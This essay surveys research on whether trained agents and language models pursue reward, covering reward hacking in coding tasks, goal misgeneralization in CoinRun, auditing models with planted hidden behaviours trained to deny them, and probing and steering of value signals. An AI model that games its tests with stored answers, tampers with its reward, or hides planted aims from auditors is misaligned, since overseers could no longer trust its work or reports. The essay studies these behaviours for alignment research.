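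A system that plans does not necessarily aim at reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that planning programs generally score a new plan with their learned value function, because the reward function produces a score only after the program has acted. A planner can therefore reject a plan that would bring a lot of reward, just as a person can refuse an addictive drug. Whether it aims at reward depends on how accurately it estimates the reward from unfamiliar plans, such as seizing the reward button.

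The other reply is that a training method that doesn't plan can produce a program that does. Suppose a simple network learns to choose the left of two levers because it gives a reward. If the experimenter switches the levers after training, the network will keep choosing left and get nothing. But a network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained on many such switches, may try the left lever a few times without success and then change to the right without further training. Its behaviour then depends on reward, even though the training method was the kind Turner had in mind.

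That makes reward an input to the second network's decisions, but perhaps only as evidence of which lever is the good one. A prospector who follows a metal detector isn't necessarily after the beeps. To find out whether the network is after the reward signal itself, we would have to let it learn that some of the rewards it sees are false, and then let it choose between a false reward and a real one.

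Turner's reasoning about the robot also depends on what the robot has noticed during training. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) writes that if a person presses the reward button where the robot can see it, the robot will presumably come to want the button pressed, and may eventually seize it. In 2022, Turner had proposed, as a solution, keeping the button away from the robot until the robot understands what pressing it would do.

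De Font-Reaulx takes a position between these two in *Two notions of a goal*. He distinguishes *target states*, the situations an agent tries to bring about, from a *success metric*, the quantity the agent uses to judge how good those situations are. For example, a person's target state may be eating an ice cream, and they may learn from a reward signal how good that is. De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as a target state, but he thinks reward is still a success metric.

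One of De Font-Reaulx's reasons is that some agents go on learning while they act. A diner who chooses between a favourite restaurant and a new one has to weigh a good meal tonight against the chance of finding somewhere better. He argues that the diner needs a common measure to compare them, so reward must do more than shape behaviour. That is a good argument for some common measure, though a learned estimate of value could serve as well as reward. It also doesn't apply to a program that has stopped learning. Once training ends, engineers can delete the reward function and the program will behave as before.

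### Cheating on a test

As language models improved, people noticed that the models often cheated. When asked to write a function that passes certain tests, a model might write one that returns stored answers instead of computing them. Researchers called this *reward hacking*, and some asked Turner whether it proved him wrong.

Turner answered that the phrase covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a program finds an unintended way to produce work that earns more reward, such as storing the answers. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner's essay was about reward optimisation, and he holds that nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming.

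The distinction is sound, but the original test doesn't draw it clearly. A program that stores the answers gets reward without doing the task, but it could equally be aiming at reward or at passing the tests. Passing the tests brings reward in training, so a researcher would have to offer three outcomes to distinguish the two aims.

| Outcome | Task done | Tests passed | Reward given | A program that chooses this is probably after |
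|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working function that a faulty test rejects | Yes | No | No | The task |
| Stored answers, with the reward switched off | No | Yes | No | Passing the tests |
| An altered reward record | No | No | Yes | Reward |

Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it aims at reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be after reward. But it might mean only that it wants to do well, or it might be copying how people write about AI, or it might want reward as a means to something else. Turner points out that these motives can lead to the same words and actions.

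Turner has since said what evidence would count against his view. After ordinary training, with no instruction to seek reward, a program that could either get a higher reward signal or do the task, but not both, would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by altering the stored reward. Turner still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously, but he thinks it more likely than he did before. In 2022 he assumed that a program would learn to do its tasks long before it had any concept of reward. But language models have already been trained on text about reward when this kind of training begins, so they may already reason about reward in ways that the training could strengthen.

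## Tests on trained agents and language models

Turner's prediction is about trained programs, which are also the best subjects for testing most claims about reward. Their reward functions are already written down. Researchers can also read the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, change them, and restore them afterwards, which nobody could do with a person's brain.

To find out what a program aims at, researchers still have to pull apart the things that went together with reward in training.

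### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In later tests with the coin in a random place, the agent usually ran past it and carried on to the end of the level.

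The program could still dodge enemies, so it had kept its skills. But it would have been false to say that it went right because that was more rewarding, since the reward function gave nothing for reaching the end. Someone who knew only the program's behaviour couldn't have told from the training levels whether the coin or the far right brought the reward, and in the new levels they would have wrongly picked the far right.

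A program that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so getting the coin doesn't prove that a program was pursuing it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained program got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline program. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels also affected what the program pursued. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for a program to find coins anywhere. The coin was the source of reward in all these cases, so no one could have predicted what each program would pursue from the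 reward function alone.

In another game, the program needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests brought reward. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The habit of collecting keys had continued after it stopped being useful, much as a mother's attachment to her child might continue after the signals that taught it have stopped.

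### A value estimate that the program ignored

The CoinRun program had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated the value of each situation. The critic's estimates helped train the actor, but the actor didn't use them when choosing a move.

Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, so the critic, like the actor, had learned the wrong thing. But their errors were different. When the researchers let the player pass through the wall at the end, the critic gave its highest estimate just in front of the wall. An actor following those estimates should have stopped there, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

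The critic's output is clearly a value signal, because engineers built it to be one and it helped train the behaviour. Yet a scientist who recorded only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the player would go. If brains also have a value signal that mainly serves learning, recordings of it may be a poor guide to what an animal chooses once it has learned.

None of these games separates the coin from the reward. The program's only input is the picture on the screen, so it can't detect a reward that the picture doesn't show. Even if the program chased the coin everywhere, that would be evidence that it pursues coins, which is what Turner would expect. To test whether a program pursues reward, researchers need one that can find out about its own reward.

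### Models with a planted behaviour

Language models can at least describe rewards and goals. Researchers can also train a model towards a hidden aim and check whether separate teams can work out what it is, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did in 2025.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, so asking them about it was little help. Another language model, acting as the investigator, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It ended every attempt with ten guesses, and a single correct guess could count as a success.

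| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a tool that makes the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Investigators could therefore often succeed using behaviour alone, as long as they saw plenty of it in unusual settings. Tools that used the model's internal activity gave mixed results. On average, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tools made almost no difference on a comparable group that had learned from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found mixed results in models with planted biases in medical reasoning. Internal access helped an investigator find biases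 about race, but changing the internal activity made biases about age harder to find.

These experiments have a known right answer, which experiments on people rarely do, but that answer is a behaviour and may not be an aim. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviours into models through documents and examples, with no reward function for an investigator to recover. A model that flatters everyone might be seeking approval, or it might be repeating a habit learned from thousands of flattering replies. One could test this by introducing a user who says that flattery annoys them, because a model seeking approval should then stop flattering.

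In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used a known reward. They trained a model to earn as much as possible in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model played repeatedly against a cooperative partner and learned to betray it. Afterwards it was also more selfish in other tasks, including one in which a player decides how to share a sum of money.

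So the reward had strengthened something broader than betrayal in one game. Perhaps the model had come to aim at its own payoff, or had picked up the manner of a selfish person. A game in which the generous-looking option gives the model a higher payoff would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a model that aims at its own payoff should choose that option.

### Utilities fitted to language models

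Most of a language model's preferences don't correspond to any line in a reward function, so researchers have gone back to inferring them from choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and put each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the answers:

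chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and each utility has a variance of one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%, so they were clearly not answering at random. But choosing outcomes alphabetically would also avoid cycles. The choices were also hypothetical, and the models did not receive the outcomes they chose.

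Two other results are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predicted answers of a different kind from those used to calculate them. The researchers also described situations that could lead to good or bad results with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for these situations came close to the probability-weighted average of the results' utilities, as they would if the models valued the situations for their results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

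Fitting utilities to choices still requires an assumption about how the model chooses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, need to assume less because they ask for the model's beliefs separately. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient who, by its own estimate, has a 20% chance of being ill. If it is weighing the harms of each mistake, it must regard leaving an ill patient untreated as at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Without the estimate, we couldn't tell whether the model regards a missed illness as especially bad or thinks the illness is likely. Even with the estimate, the recommendation doesn't show that the model is weighing these harms, because a model that recommends treatment to everybody would give the same answer.

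### Why a probe may restate the choices

Mazeika and colleagues also recorded the internal activity that each outcome's description produced in the models, then trained *probes*, simple formulas that make predictions from this activity. The probes predicted the utilities, and in larger models they accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models represent utility internally.

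The probes were trained on the same choices, so their success is weak evidence that the model has anything like an internal reward. Any model has to take in the information its rule for choosing needs, and a probe can find that information. If a model always prefers whichever outcome involves more money, for example, a probe could predict its choices perfectly by finding the activity that records the amount of money, even if nothing in the model represents how good an outcome is.

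Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, dealt with this better. They had the language model Gemma choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to its choices, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks. The probe's predictions had a correlation with the utilities of 0.87 on tasks it had not seen and 0.83 on tasks from an unfamiliar topic. A second probe, trained for comparison on a separate model that only encodes what a text is about, did worse.

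They then kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences by telling Gemma to play an evil character. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average score for harmless tasks on the same subjects.

| Probe trained on | Ordinary assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's internal activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The separate text program | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The first probe's scores reversed, which suggests that it detected something closer to what the character preferred. A probe that only detected harmful content should have kept giving harmful tasks lower scores, as the second probe did.

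### Changing the activity to change the choice

The next step is to alter the activity and see whether the choice changes, which researchers call *steering*. Gilg and colleagues took the pattern of activity that their probe detected, added it while Gemma processed the description of one task, and subtracted it for the other task. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the chance that Gemma picked a given task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it. A random pattern of the same size had no effect. They ran every pair in both orders, so the steering wasn't simply making Gemma choose whichever task came first.

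This is the best evidence so far that a language model contains a quantity that explains choice as reward is supposed to. Researchers can measure the quantity for a task the model has never had to choose, use the measurement to predict the model's choice, and change the choice by changing the quantity. But the evidence has weaknesses. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, found that steering had only a weak effect. For the later experiment, Gilg and colleagues first tried 50 pairs to find the best place in the network to steer, and they chose the range of steering strengths to report after seeing the results.

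The probe predicted the utilities of Qwen, a larger model, even better than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.94, but steering had no comparable effect on Qwen's choices. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee control, but the result also doesn't show that the signal plays no part in Qwen's choices. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probing and steering for signals of truth and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of signal, model and network layer, the pattern that detected the signal best was not the one that changed behaviour most.

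It is also unclear what the pattern in Gemma represents, since the probe scores true statements higher than false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found something similar in a smaller Qwen model. The pattern that best separated opinions the model supported from those it opposed had a correlation of 0.995 with a pattern that separated true from false statements about the order of the alphabet.

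Steering with this pattern changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When Lu and colleagues steered the model toward a false answer, it sometimes gave false reasons for that answer. For example, it justified the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that *i* comes before *h*.

The signal could therefore reflect agreement rather than reward, since a person can agree that a statement is true without welcoming it. Researchers could test this by comparing true bad news with false good news. The bad news should score higher if the signal reflects agreement, and the good news should score higher if it reflects reward.

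### Pleasure, pain and the number 2

Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied pleasure and pain more directly in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They asked a small Gemma model to earn as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. In a preliminary test, the model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain, and often gave up a point by choosing 2 when it came with pleasure.

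Bianco and Shiller then found the difference in the model's internal activity between pleasure and pain prompts, and used it to steer the model. At some later layers, this changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. But pleasure always went with 2 and pain with 3, so this difference may partly encode the numbers. As a check, they also steered with a pattern that makes the model more likely to write "2" simply because of how the network produces its output. That worked too, even though this second pattern has nothing to do with pleasure. So a change in choice isn't enough to show that researchers have changed a reward.

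A good test would be to swap the numbers, so that pleasure is attached to 3 and pain to 2. The original pattern should then push the model towards 3 if it encodes pleasure and towards 2 if it encodes the number 2.

### A signal for being on the right track

A language model might have a signal of value that it doesn't use to choose between options. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a signal in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used written games in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. Once the player has discovered the rule, it satisfies the rule at some point in the next paragraph. They compared Qwen's activity just before and just after that point, and called the difference the value axis.

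This measure doesn't depend on Qwen's own choices, because another model had written the games. The signal also predicted Qwen's behaviour on competition mathematics problems, where it dropped just before Qwen wrote something like "Wait" and tried another approach. Raising the signal made Qwen change course less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

But the signal was a poor predictor of which option Qwen would choose. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over a few others.

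| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the preferred word | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word has the highest value signal | 21% | 36% |

Training raised the signal for the preferred word, but in most trials another word still scored higher. Raising the signal for a word in the question also did not make the untrained model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues found a second pattern by comparing a paragraph written after the player's first approval with the one before it. Steering with this pattern raised the rate of choosing a word from 37.7% to 44.1%, a much smaller effect than Gilg and colleagues found for tasks.

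Jiang and colleagues suggest that the first signal tracks confidence in the present course, while the second tracks how good something is. If people have similar signals, the first might explain why a man who has started a workout finishes it, and the second why he went to the gym.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for single units in language models that track expected success. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. They called the 1% of units the probe relied on most "value neurons". They also identified "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicted how much each paragraph of an answer raised or lowered the chance of success. They measured that chance by having the model finish the answer many times from the same point, which can't be done with an animal.

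Switching off the value neurons in one layer at a time cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. Switching off the same number of random units left the score at 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons hardly affected the recall of facts, which the researchers tested for one layer.

The damage, though striking, doesn't show that these units represent value. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car from arriving, even though the fuel line doesn't carry an estimate of the arrival time. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with those unusually active in general. A more convincing test would be to raise the signal for one of two possible solutions and see whether the model pursues that one.

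### Rewarding a ruler

Nearly all of these experiments start from a model's choices, its opinions or its chances of success. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started from reward in *How's it going*. They built a maze out of emoji with no strong good or bad associations, and trained language models by rewarding them for reaching a ruler and punishing them for reaching a card index. They then extracted the patterns of activity associated with moves towards each. They got the same effects when they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, so the patterns did not depend on the particular emoji used.

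Steering with the patterns also had effects outside the maze. It changed how positive the model's language was, how confident it was, how often it changed course and how often it refused harmless requests, even in the original model, which had never been in the maze. According to the paper on the same work, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the punishment pattern makes words about failure and impossibility more likely. In models trained on the maze, the reward pattern was also more active when the model answered mathematics questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence.

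Han and colleagues infer that reward training uses a signal already present in language models that tracks how well things are going for the model's goals. They call this signal *functional welfare* and make no claim about whether the model feels anything. Their reading is reasonable, but after training, the rewarded moves are also the ones the model has learned to make. The signal could therefore just as easily represent what the model is supposed to do as what is good for it.

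One way to support such a claim is to check whether different signs of welfare change together. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* measured welfare in several ways and found that the measures agreed more in larger models, which also tried to end bad experiences when they could. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that if a model's cheerful language, confidence and willingness to help did not change together, the model might not be in any single state of welfare. Agreement among these signs is not conclusive, because a language model could learn it by imitating people's writing, in which cheerfulness, confidence and offers of help tend to occur together.

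Han also doubts that the trained model likes the ruler outside the maze, although the team did not study this rigorously. If Han is right, the model learned from the reward where to go but did not come to like the ruler.

Unlike most of the other studies, the maze study has an independent measure of reward, but Gilg and colleagues have the stronger test of choice. Researchers could combine the two by adding the reward pattern from the maze to the description of one of two unrelated tasks. If the model then chose that task more often, and a random pattern of equal strength had no such effect, this would show that a signal identified from reward can change a choice that wasn't used to identify it.
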